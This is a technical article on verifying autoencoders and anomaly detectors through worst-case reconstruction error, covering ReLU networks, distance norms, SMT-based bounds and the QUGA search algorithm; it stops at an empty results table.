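# Worst-Case Error as a Specification for Verifying Autoencoders and Anomaly Detectors

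## What it means to verify a network that has no labels

The worst-case error of an autoencoder is the largest gap between an input and the network's reconstruction of it, over all inputs in a region the user chooses. *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Böing, Roy and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as something a computer could prove about a neural network trained without labels, meaning without a correct answer attached to each training example. *Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Böing, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at TU Dortmund, developed the idea and extended it to anomaly detectors.

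The proposal belongs to neural network verification, a branch of computer science that uses algorithms to prove that a network meets a written requirement, an aim it takes from software engineering. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets by reducing some measure of error over a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, and the rule can be fragile. Researchers have built many adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer. In one well-known case, an image classifier mistook a turtle for a gun. Most work on ruling out such cases concerns classifiers, which learn from labelled data. It is less obvious what a proof should establish for networks that learn from unlabelled data.

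### Autoencoders and anomaly detectors

An autoencoder f takes in a list of N numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and puts out another list of N numbers. Training pushes the output towards a copy of the input. Copying would be trivial if the network could pass everything straight through, so designers place a narrow layer in the middle, the bottleneck, with fewer dimensions than the input. The layers up to the bottleneck form the encoder, which compresses the input. The layers after it form the decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error

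L(x) = ‖f(x) − x‖₂²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between input and output, coordinate by coordinate. Each example serves as its own target, so nobody has to label anything. A common use is to clean noise out of images, medical scans among them. The bottleneck has room only for the main patterns in the data, and random noise mostly fails to get through.

An anomaly detector assigns each input x an anomaly score Anom(x) and classifies the input as anomalous when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Banks use such detectors to look for fraudulent card payments. An autoencoder's reconstruction error can serve as the score because it is usually low where training examples were plentiful and high where they were rare.

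### From testing to proof

The usual way to evaluate either kind of network is to run it on a finite set of examples and average the results. But even a tiny box around one input contains infinitely many others, so however many samples we draw from the box, their largest error is only a lower bound on the largest error in the box. On one artificial set of sine-shaped signals, Böing and colleagues found errors of at most 0.211 by random sampling, while a systematic search put the true maximum at 0.297, give or take 0.025.

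Verification uses a proof instead of a sample of inputs. A specification defines a region (a set of inputs, usually infinite) and a property that every input in the region must satisfy. Given a network and a specification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region or find a counterexample. The field has shared file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams used these formats to compete on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

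A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They use an over-approximation, which is an easily computed set containing every output the network can produce from inputs in the region. If everything in that set has the desired property, the network is safe on the region. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that lack the property.

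An unsound verifier is worse than an incomplete one, since a false proof looks just like a true one. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that an earlier team's certifier, a program that declares individual classifications safe against small changes to the input, was unsound. They trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug then made the certifier's limit on how fast the outputs could change far too low. The certifier rated 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues constructed adversarial examples, within the supposedly safe distance, for 8,682 of the images it had passed.

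### ReLU networks and their affine pieces

A finite computation can settle a claim about infinitely many inputs because these networks are simple within a small enough part of the input space. Each layer applies an affine function, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, and then applies an activation function to each coordinate. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its value along unchanged.

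Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and the output

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

When x is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. When x is between 0 and 1, only the left-hand neuron is on and the output is x. When x is above 1, both are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The network therefore clips x to the range from 0 to 1, and its graph is three connected straight segments.

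Larger ReLU networks have the same structure in more dimensions. The activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron acts as either zero or the identity, so the network reduces to one affine function. The inputs that share a pattern form an affine piece with flat sides, because each neuron adds one linear inequality that those inputs must satisfy. A property of the network holds on a region if it holds on every affine piece that the region touches.

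The difficulty is the number of pieces. Each of k neurons has two states, which allows up to 2^k activation patterns. The autoencoders that Böing and colleagues tested have five ReLU neurons and so at most 32 patterns, but a network with 100 such neurons could have more than 10^30. The true count is often lower. In the clipping network a fourth pattern, with the left-hand neuron off and the other on, would need an x that is both below 0 and above 1. Different patterns can also produce the same function. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, gives a network of three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

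max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Four of the eight conceivable patterns cover the whole plane except the borders between pieces, and those four produce only two distinct functions, x₁ and x₂.

Bollig also shows that an algorithm can decide any property of a ReLU network stated with linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers over the real numbers. So a sound and complete verifier is possible in principle for these properties, however long it may take to run. Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no affine pieces, and Böing notes that verifiers have had to rely on over-approximation for them.

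### Three ways to measure distance

Specifications for both autoencoders and classifiers need a measure of how far apart two lists of numbers are. The L1 distance, or Manhattan distance, is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding coordinates. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference. Suppose an autoencoder receives (10, 20) and returns (13, 16). The coordinates differ by 3 and 4, so the L1 distance is 3 + 4 = 7, the L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the L∞ distance is 4.

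The choice of distance matters for proof because linear inequalities can express a limit on the L1 or L∞ distance, and they suit the flat-sided pieces of a ReLU network. The points within a given L2 distance of a centre form a round ball, which no finite set of linear inequalities describes exactly. Böing and colleagues therefore prove bounds in L∞, although they train their autoencoders on squared L2 error. A bound in one distance implies a bound in the other, since in N dimensions the L2 distance is at most √N times the L∞ distance, but the implied bound can be loose. For a signal of 35 measurements, a proved L∞ bound of 0.3 allows an L2 error of up to about 1.77.

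### Where the label enters

For a classifier the standard specification is local robustness. The network gives each class a score, F(x)[i] for class i, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Around a reference input x*, which the network assigns to class i, one takes every input within an L∞ distance ε. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write the requirement as follows:

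for every x′ with ‖x′ − x*‖∞ ≤ ε and every class j ≠ i, F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0.

The formula says that every input near x* gets the same label as x*. Only a change in the highest-scoring class violates it, so the scores can change by any amount as long as that class stays the same. The formula only requires the network to keep its own answer, so if that answer is wrong at x*, a proof guarantees the same mistake over the whole region. A proof of stability becomes a proof of correctness only if someone confirms that i is the right class for x*.

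Labels fill this role because nobody knows how to write the definition they stand in for. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Labelled examples are easier to obtain than a definition, but they have limits. Geng and colleagues show an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that is labelled 7 but fits an activation pattern they had proved to imply the answer 1. They offer it as a sign that the data can be imperfect. They also found that certified neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the test images. A new digit may lie much further from its nearest training image than an adversarial example does, so the neighbourhoods that a verifier can certify are too small to reach it.

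An autoencoder lacks even this imperfect support. It outputs a list of numbers instead of choosing a class, and nobody has labeled its training examples.

### What can take the label's place

The most direct replacement for labels is a trusted model of correct behaviour that is independent of the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, which derives specifications from existing algorithms that experts trust. Its test cases are networks that choose video quality during streaming or control congestion in computer networks, and the resulting specifications exposed previously unknown vulnerabilities. A second network can also serve as the reference, if the property is that both networks give the same answer throughout a region. This kind of specification has the best claim to be about correctness, but it requires a trusted model, and people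 often turn to unsupervised learning because they have no good description of the data. Even where experts can write requirements by hand, *AutoSpec* (2024) identifies the dependence on experts as a limit on current verification methods.

A specification based on a reference point needs less. It keeps x* from the classifier's specification, drops the class, and requires every input within ε of x* to have an output within δ of f(x*). Böing introduced this property for autoencoders as ε-δ robustness, modeled on the textbook definition of continuity, and used it to prove that an autoencoder removes noise, meaning that distorted versions of a clean signal all produce outputs close to the same result. However, a useless autoencoder that returns one fixed output for every input is also ε-δ robust for any choice of ε and δ.

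In an anomaly detector, the threshold τ can substitute for labels because it divides all inputs into normal and anomalous, which makes the detector a two-class classifier. One can then take an input classified as normal and try to prove that the largest anomaly score in the region around it stays below τ, so that no small change to the input raises an alarm. The converse property is that every input in a region scores above τ. Both properties rely on the detector's own division of the inputs, which depends on a threshold that somebody chose. Böing sets τ so that 80% of the training points score at or below it, which means that roughly a fifth of the training data may count as anomalous.

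Every autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so the input itself can serve as the correct output. Over most regions of interest, the exact requirement f(x) = x cannot be met, because the bottleneck has too few dimensions to preserve every input. A usable specification requires the distance between x and f(x) to stay at or below some bound for every x in the region, and the smallest bound that holds is the worst-case error. Böing and colleagues chose this specification, which needs no reference input or trusted model. A network that returns one fixed output passes every test of ε-δ robustness but fails this one if the region contains inputs far from that output. However, the specification measures how closely the network copies its input, and people seldom want an autoencoder for copying. One that removes noise well, for example, must return something different from the noisy input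 it received.

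## The definition of worst-case error

Böing and colleagues state their specification in two definitions. Both concern an autoencoder f and a function dist that assigns a non-negative distance to any two lists of N real numbers. For a chosen number ε > 0, an ε-adversarial example is an input x with

dist(x, f(x)) > ε.

The worst-case error of f over a region A is

wce(f, A) = sup { dist(x, f(x)) : x ∈ A }.

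The supremum (sup) of a set of numbers is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. If the set has a maximum, the supremum is that maximum. The numbers below 1 have no maximum, but their supremum is 1.

The worst-case error is at most ε exactly when A contains no ε-adversarial example. Proving that A contains none therefore gives an upper bound of ε on the worst-case error, and finding one gives a lower bound of ε.

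An ε-adversarial example can lie anywhere, near the training data or far from it, because only the distance to its own output counts. Unlike adversarial examples against classifiers, it need not be an altered version of an original input. Whether a large error is a problem depends on where the input lies, which is one reason the definition includes a region. If a bank uses reconstruction error to detect fraud, for example, a fraudulent payment should have a large error.

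The 2020 definition allows any distance function. Böing's dissertation narrowed this to a metric. A metric is symmetric, is zero only between identical lists, and satisfies the triangle inequality, dist(x, z) ≤ dist(x, y) + dist(y, z), so a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. The L1, L2 and L∞ distances are metrics, but the squared L2 distance, which autoencoders minimise in training, violates the triangle inequality. On the number line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

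### Why the user has to supply a bounded region

The worst-case error of a ReLU autoencoder with a bottleneck is infinite over all possible inputs. The network has finitely many affine pieces, so some of them extend to infinity, widening like a cone. On such a piece, the output can match the input's movement in at most as many independent directions as the bottleneck has dimensions. If the input keeps moving in any other direction within the piece, the reconstruction error grows without bound.

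On a bounded region, the worst-case error is finite, because the network computes a continuous function and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a finite maximum. If the region is closed, some input in it has the worst-case error; otherwise, the errors may only come arbitrarily close to that value.

The network does not determine which inputs matter, so Böing and colleagues let the user choose A. They expect the choice to depend on the application, the training data and other domain knowledge. For heartbeat recordings, they took a representative signal for each of the two main classes and included every signal within 0.25 of it at each time step. Enlarging a region can raise the worst-case error but never lower it. The worst-case error over two regions together is the larger of their separate values, so one badly chosen part of a region can determine the result for the whole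 region.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Böing and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an autoencoder that has two inputs and a single ReLU neuron as its bottleneck:

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f(x₁, x₂) = (2h, −2h).

The region is the square in which both x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the distance is L∞.

When x₁ ≤ x₂, the neuron is off and the output is (0, 0). The error is then the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which is at most 1 in the square.

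When x₁ > x₂, the neuron is on and h = x₁ − x₂. The differences between input and output are

x₁ − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − x₁ in the first coordinate, and

x₂ + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ in the second.

Since |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 1, each difference is at most 2 + 1 = 3 in absolute value. At the corner (1, −1), the output is (4, −4), so both differences reach this limit. The worst-case error is therefore 3.

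Inputs with an error above 2 cover 1/12 of the square's area, and those with an error above 2.9 cover only 1/1,200. A random sample of a few hundred points would probably include none with an error above 2.9.

The maximum lies at a corner of the square because, on each affine piece, the error in any one coordinate is the absolute value of an affine function. Such a function is always largest at some corner of the piece, and in this example the corners of the two pieces are also corners of the square. Böing found that the worst inputs for trained autoencoders also usually lay at a corner of the region. He explains that the autoencoders were trained on inputs inside the region, so the error should grow towards its edge.

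### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Let x* be a clean reference signal and x a slightly distorted version of it. Worst-case error compares the input x with the output f(x). Two other properties involve the same signals but measure different things.

Böing's ε-δ robustness compares the two outputs, f(x*) and f(x). An autoencoder is ε-δ robust at x* if

dist(x*, x) < ε implies dist(f(x*), f(x)) < δ.

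For a fixed δ, the largest ε for which this holds measures how much distortion the network tolerates. In the toy network at x* = (0.5, 0), the output can move up to four times as far as the input, so if the output may move by at most δ = 0.2, the network tolerates a distortion of up to ε = 0.05.

Earlier research on variational autoencoders used the same comparison. The encoder of a variational autoencoder produces a probability distribution, and the decoder's input is sampled from it, so one input can lead to many outputs. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) calls such a network r-robust to a distortion if the reconstruction of the distorted input is more likely than not to be within r of the reconstruction of the original input. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) replaces "more likely than not" with a probability greater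 than ε. Böing's definition uses ε for a distance instead.

The remaining comparison is between the clean signal x* and the output f(x) for the distorted signal x. It is the natural choice when the autoencoder has to repair its input. Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, used it for a control system they studied with engineers at the Technical University of Munich. A sensor records a signal, an autoencoder cleans it, and a controller acts on the result. The sensor sometimes produces spikes, which are brief jumps in the recorded value.

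Pal and Johnson trained a five-layer autoencoder on 2,057 signals of 100 time points each, then added one spike at a random time to each of 363 test signals. Given upper and lower limits on the size of a fault, their software computed bounds on the network's possible outputs. They then checked whether those bounds stayed inside a permitted band around the fault-free signal.

Pal and Johnson report one example in detail. With a permitted band of ±0.0389, the output bounds stayed inside the band at all 100 time points. With a band of ±0.0233, they stayed inside at 95, a "percentage robustness" of 95%. A second measure, the "un-robustness grade", divides the largest deviation by the permitted one, and any value above 1 is a failure. For the narrower band, the grade was 0.0363/0.0233, or about 1.55. The same deviation of 0.0363 falls just within the wider band, so the result depends on how much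 error the controller can tolerate. Pal and Johnson wrote that they knew of no earlier verification work on autoencoders, although Böing and colleagues had published theirs two years before.

In the toy network, the three comparisons can give quite different numbers. For x* = (0.5, 0) the output is (1, −1), and for x = (0.6, −0.1) it is (1.4, −1.4). In L∞ distance, x is 1.3 away from its own output, the two outputs are 0.4 apart, and the output for x is 1.4 away from x*.

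### From robustness to a bound on the error

The triangle inequality connects the three comparisons. Suppose f is ε-δ robust at x*, and let e = dist(x*, f(x*)) be the error at the reference point, which takes one run of the network to compute. For any x within ε of x*, going from x* to f(x) by way of f(x*) gives

dist(x*, f(x)) ≤ dist(x*, f(x*)) + dist(f(x*), f(x)) < e + δ.

Going from x to f(x) by way of x* then gives

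dist(x, f(x)) ≤ dist(x, x*) + dist(x*, f(x)) < ε + e + δ.

The worst-case error over the ball of radius ε around x* is therefore at most ε + e + δ. In the toy network at (0.5, 0), with ε = 0.1, the values are e = 1 and δ = 0.4. The bound is 1.5 and the true worst-case error is 1.3.

A proof of robustness limits the distance from the network's output to f(x*), its reconstruction of the clean signal, so the output could be as far as δ + e from the clean signal itself. Böing verified an autoencoder around a clean sine curve of 30 time steps with ε = 0.288 and δ = 0.1. He concluded that every signal within 0.288 of the clean curve comes out within 0.1 of it, but this also requires e to be close to zero.

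The triangle inequality also shows why worst-case error is an awkward specification for a network that removes noise. A perfect denoiser would return x* for every input in the ball, so its worst-case error would be ε, the distance from x* to the farthest inputs. If a network has a smaller worst-case error w, its output for one of those farthest inputs is within w of the input, and so at least ε − w from x*. The network has therefore left some of the noise in. For denoising, a proved limit on dist(x*, f(x)) is closer to what the user wants.

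### Average error and downstream accuracy

The usual measure of an autoencoder is its mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over all coordinates and test examples. If the L∞ worst-case error over A is at most w, the mean squared error on test examples from A is at most w². But a mean squared error of at most w² does not guarantee a worst-case error of at most w. The toy network's squared error per coordinate averages exactly 1 over the whole square but is 9 at the corner (1, −1).

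Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, give a larger example using variational autoencoders on MNIST handwritten digits. They measure how far the reconstruction is from the clean image, which stays fixed while the input varies. After standard training, the mean squared error on unaltered test images was 0.0023. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, an attack designed to spoil the reconstruction raised the error to 0.0873. The proved upper bound for changes of this size was 0.1426, which holds with at least 95% probability over the network's random draws.

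A second network, trained to keep its worst-case error low, had almost the same average error as the first on unaltered images, 0.0027, but its worst-case error was proved to be at most 0.0089. The attack on the first network produced an error nearly ten times that bound, a difference that the average errors don't show.

Mean squared error still has the advantage of reflecting how often different inputs occur. The worst-case error gives every point of A the same weight, however unlikely, so a network can have a high worst-case error while working well on nearly every input it receives.

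People also judge an autoencoder by its downstream accuracy, which is how well another program performs on the autoencoder's output or on the compressed input. For example, they might train a classifier on the compressed data and count its mistakes. Böing and colleagues object that this count depends on the quality of both the autoencoder and the classifier. They prefer to give each component its own guarantee, as software engineers do when they verify a program module by module.

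That makes it easier to locate a fault, but copying well is different from being useful, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other. Suppose an autoencoder adds 0.5 to the brightness of every pixel and otherwise copies perfectly. Its worst-case error is 0.5, yet a classifier trained on its outputs loses no information. Another autoencoder might have a much smaller worst-case error but erase the one faint detail that separates two classes.

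### Two extreme networks

The identity map, f(x) = x, has a worst-case error of zero over every region, but it is useless as an anomaly detector because it gives every input a score of zero. Trained networks can come close to the identity map, a failure called the identity shortcut. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes networks that become nearly identity maps during training and then reconstruct normal and anomalous samples equally well. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) treats the shortcut as a fundamental challenge for reconstruction-based detectors. *BoRAD* (2026) attributes it to excess capacity and argues that a useful network should preserve the structure of normal inputs without being able to preserve arbitrary ones.

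A bottleneck rules out an exact identity map because, as *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) points out, a network cannot recover every possible input from a code with too few dimensions. But it can still copy perfectly on part of the input space. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) demonstrates this with training data on the line x₁ = x₂. One bottleneck neuron is enough to reproduce every training point, and the same network also reproduces points on the line far beyond the data. A detector therefore needs large errors on anomalies as well as a low worst-case error on normal inputs.

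The opposite extreme is the constant map, which is perfectly robust because it returns the same output c for every input, but reconstructs only c. Its worst-case error is the distance from c to the furthest point of the region. If the region contains two inputs at distance D from each other, this error is at least D/2, because by the triangle inequality c cannot be closer than D/2 to both.

In a small region, however, a constant map can have a low worst-case error. Over the square from the worked example, the network that always returns (0, 0) has a worst-case error of 1, a third of the toy network's. No autoencoder with a single bottleneck neuron can do better there, because of the lower limit set by the bottleneck. Over a ball around one clean signal, a constant map that returns that signal is a perfect denoiser. Worst-case error can show that such a map is useless only if the region includes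 other signals that the network should keep apart.

The table gives the largest L∞ distance that each comparison can produce over the ball of radius ε around x*.

| Network | x and f(x) | f(x*) and f(x) | x* and f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity map | 0 | ε | ε |
| Constant map returning c | ε + ‖x* − c‖∞ | 0 | ‖x* − c‖∞ |
| Toy network, x* = (0.5, 0), ε = 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

A constant map can detect some anomalies even though it doesn't reconstruct its inputs. Its reconstruction error is the input's distance from c, so if c lies in the middle of the normal data, inputs far from the data get high scores. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) uses this effect in a network whose bottleneck learns the range of normal values for each feature. When an input lies far enough outside those ranges in every feature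 they constrain, the network's output is nearly constant, and the error grows with the input's distance from that output. Unlike a constant map, the network still reconstructs inputs inside the normal ranges.

### What the choice of distance changes

The L∞ error depends only on the worst coordinate. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces a signal of 35 measurements perfectly except for one value, which is off by 0.3. The L∞ and L2 errors are both 0.3, and the mean squared error is about 0.0026. If all 35 values are off by 0.3, the L∞ error stays the same, but the L2 error grows by a factor of √35 and the mean squared error rises to 0.09.

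A proved L∞ bound limits the error in every coordinate but does not determine how many coordinates reach the limit. Converting it to an L2 bound multiplies it by √N, where N is the number of coordinates, because all of them might reach the limit. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the factor is 28. In the toy network, where N = 2, both coordinates are off by 3 at the worst input, so the L2 error reaches the full 3√2, or about 4.24. An L2 bound also holds in L∞ without an added factor, because no single difference can exceed the L2 distance. Pal and Johnson's percentage robustness provides some of the information missing from an L∞ bound by counting the time points at which the output stays within the limits.

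The choice of norm can also change which input counts as the worst. An input with coordinate errors of 3 and 0 is worse in L∞ than one with errors of 2 and 2, but better in L1. If one coordinate is a temperature in degrees and another is a voltage in millivolts, the same numerical error means something different in each, so a single L∞ bound only makes sense after rescaling. Pal and Johnson rescale their signals before training, and Diop and Plantevit scale every feature to the range from −1 to 1.

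Anomaly detectors often use an average error as the score instead of the largest error. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) scores a window of readings by the squared error averaged over all sensors and time steps, so a single bad reading has little effect on the score. *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025) computes 784 squared errors for each image, one for each position in a 28 × 28 grid, and averages only the ten largest. If a proof shows that no coordinate is off by more than w, neither score can exceed w². But one large error does not guarantee a score above the threshold, because it is averaged with other errors that may be small.

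## Computing the worst-case error with a constraint solver

We found the toy network's worst-case error by hand by treating its two affine pieces separately. Böing and colleagues automate this kind of argument with QUGA (quality guarantees for autoencoders), which repeatedly uses a constraint solver to check whether any input in the region has an error above a given ε. QUGA requires ReLU or purely affine neurons, an L1 or L∞ distance, and a region made up of finitely many polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat sides, such as boxes. It finds the worst-case error to an accuracy the user chooses.

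### Satisfiability modulo theories

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. In the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, each variable is either true or false. The formula "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable, because it is true when p is false and q is true. The formula "p and not p" is unsatisfiable.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) replaces the true-or-false variables with statements about other objects, and a theory defines what those statements mean. QUGA uses the theory of linear real arithmetic, in which variables stand for real numbers and the basic statements are linear equations and inequalities, such as 3x + 2y > 5. These can be combined into larger formulas with "and", "or" and "not". A formula may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable.

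As Böing describes, an SMT solver first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, which leaves an ordinary SAT problem. Each solution to that problem specifies which inequalities must hold and which must fail. A linear programming solver, which handles such sets of conditions efficiently, then checks whether any real numbers meet all of them. If some do, the SMT solver returns "satisfiable" and the numbers. If not, it tries the next SAT solution, and it returns "unsatisfiable" when none are left.

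Take the formula

(x > 2 or x < −1) and x + y = 0 and y > 0.

The solver might start with x > 2. Then y = −x is below −2, which contradicts y > 0. With x < −1, the list has a solution, such as x = −2 and y = 2, so the formula is satisfiable.

To prove a bound on the error, QUGA constructs a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the region contains a counterexample to the bound. If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, the bound holds.

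### The formula for an ε-adversarial example

The formula joins a description of the network, a description of the region and the claim that the error exceeds ε. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", it is

φ_network ∧ φ_region ∧ φ_error.

The network part has a variable for the output of every neuron. For an affine neuron, it contains the equation that computes the output from the previous layer. For a ReLU neuron with weighted input s and output h, it contains the equation for s and the choice

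(s < 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (s ≥ 0 ∧ h = s).

Without these choices, the formula would describe just one affine piece, and a linear programming solver could handle it alone.

The region part lists the linear inequalities that define each polytope and joins the polytopes with "or". A box around a signal of 35 measurements needs 70 inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each measurement.

The error part says that at least one coordinate of the output y differs from the input x by more than ε, in one direction or the other. For the toy network on its square, the whole formula is:

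- **Network:** s = x₁ − x₂, the ReLU choice for s and h, y₁ = 2h, y₂ = −2h
- **Region:** −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- **Error:** x₁ − y₁ > ε ∨ y₁ − x₁ > ε ∨ x₂ − y₂ > ε ∨ y₂ − x₂ > ε

The L1 distance takes slightly more work because it adds up absolute values. For each coordinate, Bollig introduces an extra variable, sets it to whichever of xᵢ − yᵢ and yᵢ − xᵢ is not negative, and limits the sum of these variables. These constraints are still linear. The L2 distance would need squares such as (x₁ − y₁)², which are nonlinear. SMT solvers exist for nonlinear arithmetic, but Böing and colleagues consider their complexity "prohibitively high".

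Böing and colleagues prove that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the region contains an ε-adversarial example, and that the solver's values for x are then such an example. If an ε-adversarial example exists, running the network on it produces neuron values that satisfy the network part of the formula. The example satisfies the other parts because it lies in the region and has an error above ε. Conversely, if the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the values for x determine every neuron's value, layer by layer, up to the output. The assignment therefore describes a real run of the network on an input in the region with an error above ε.

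### The binary search

A satisfiable formula puts the worst-case error above ε, and an unsatisfiable one puts it at or below ε. QUGA uses these answers to narrow down the value as follows:

1. Start from any guess for ε. If the formula is satisfiable, double the upper value until it becomes unsatisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable at the start, halve the lower value until it becomes satisfiable.
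2. The worst-case error now lies between the lower value and the upper value. Test the midpoint. If the formula is satisfiable there, the midpoint becomes the new lower value, and otherwise it becomes the new upper value.
3. Repeat until the gap is smaller than twice the chosen accuracy, then return the midpoint.

If the halving in step 1 goes below the chosen accuracy, the algorithm stops and returns that value, which is already close enough.

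The table shows the search on the toy network, whose worst-case error is 3. The search uses a starting guess of 1 and an accuracy of 0.25. The inputs are examples of what a solver could return.

| ε tested | Answer | Interval after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | satisfiable: (0.5, −0.5) has error 1.5 | above 1 |
| 2 | satisfiable: (0.8, −0.8) has error 2.4 | above 1 |
| 4 | unsatisfiable | 1 to 4 |
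| 2.5 | satisfiable: (0.9, −0.9) has error 2.7 | 2.5 to 4 |
| 3.25 | unsatisfiable | 2.5 to 3.25 |
| 2.875 | satisfiable: (1, −0.9) has error 2.9 | 2.875 to 3.25 |

The gap is now 0.375, which is below 0.5, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 3.0625. During the doubling, the published algorithm leaves the lower value at 1, although the result for ε = 2 has already ruled out everything up to 2. It also does not use the actual error of the inputs it finds. If the first query had returned the corner (1, −1), that input alone would have established a lower bound of 3.

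Böing and colleagues prove that the search always ends with a value within the chosen accuracy of the worst-case error. The doubling stops because the worst-case error over a bounded region is finite, and each later query halves the interval. The returned value can be lower than the true worst-case error, but the upper end of the final interval, 3.25 here, is a guaranteed upper bound.

### What each query costs

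The binary search needs few queries because their number grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the worst-case error to the accuracy. Improving the accuracy from 0.25 to 0.001 takes only about eight more. The formula is also compact, since the number of equations and inequalities grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the number of flat sides of the region.

Answering a query takes the most computation, especially when the answer is "unsatisfiable". In the toy network with ε = 3.25, the neuron has two states and the error part has four inequalities, so a proof has to exclude eight combinations. An autoencoder with 35 inputs and five ReLU neurons has up to 32 activation patterns and 70 error inequalities, or up to 2,240 combinations. Each additional ReLU neuron can double the number. Böing adds that a general-purpose SMT solver does unnecessary work because it does not exploit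 dependencies between neurons. Some neurons may never turn on in the region, and others may only turn on together.

Exponential growth is probably unavoidable in general. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for any "yes" answer, and it is NP-complete if one can also translate every other problem in NP into it. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They considered whether some input that meets given linear constraints leads to an output that meets others, and showed how to translate a version of SAT into this question.

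*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out flaws in the original proofs but reports no reason to doubt the result. One argument used an input as the evidence for a "yes" answer, which works only if there is a suitable input whose coordinates can be written with few enough digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses the on-or-off state of every ReLU neuron as evidence. Once those states are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The same evidence works for QUGA's formula if it also includes the coordinate with the large error.

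*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-complete even for ReLU networks with layers of only four neurons. The networks in that proof can be very deep, so they still contain many ReLU neurons. Bounding reconstruction error is as hard as bounding the output of any single-output ReLU network N, because we can build a second network that copies its input x and adds N(x) to the first coordinate. The second network's reconstruction error is exactly |N(x)|.

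These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. But they explain why solvers that work well on small networks can fail abruptly on larger ones.

### The 2020 experiments

Böing and colleagues tested QUGA with the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 on autoencoders with 35 inputs, a bottleneck of five ReLU neurons and 35 affine outputs. KDD-OpenSource's *QUGA*, a public code repository, contains the program and instructions for repeating the experiments.

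One dataset was artificial. It combined a short sine wave, with a period of 35 time steps, and a long one, with a period of 105, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to every measurement. Cutting the data into windows of 35 steps gave four kinds of segment: a full cycle of the short wave, and the beginning, middle and end of the long one. The other dataset was ECG5000, a public collection of heartbeat recordings. Each heartbeat has 140 time steps, so it gave four windows, or eight kinds of segment across the two main classes.

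For the sine waves, the region is a box around the clean curve, 0.2 wide in every dimension. Böing and colleagues write that it contains most of the training data. That can be true of individual measurements, but a window lies in the box only if all 35 of its measurements do. Even if the box extends 0.2 to either side of the curve, and so covers about 95% of individual measurements, it contains only about a fifth of the windows. For the heartbeats, the boxes extend 0.25 to either side of each class's average signal.

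The table compares QUGA's results, which are accurate to within 0.025, with the largest L∞ error found by random sampling in the same box. "Lower" and "upper" distinguish the two classes within each ECG window.

| Segment | QUGA | Sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
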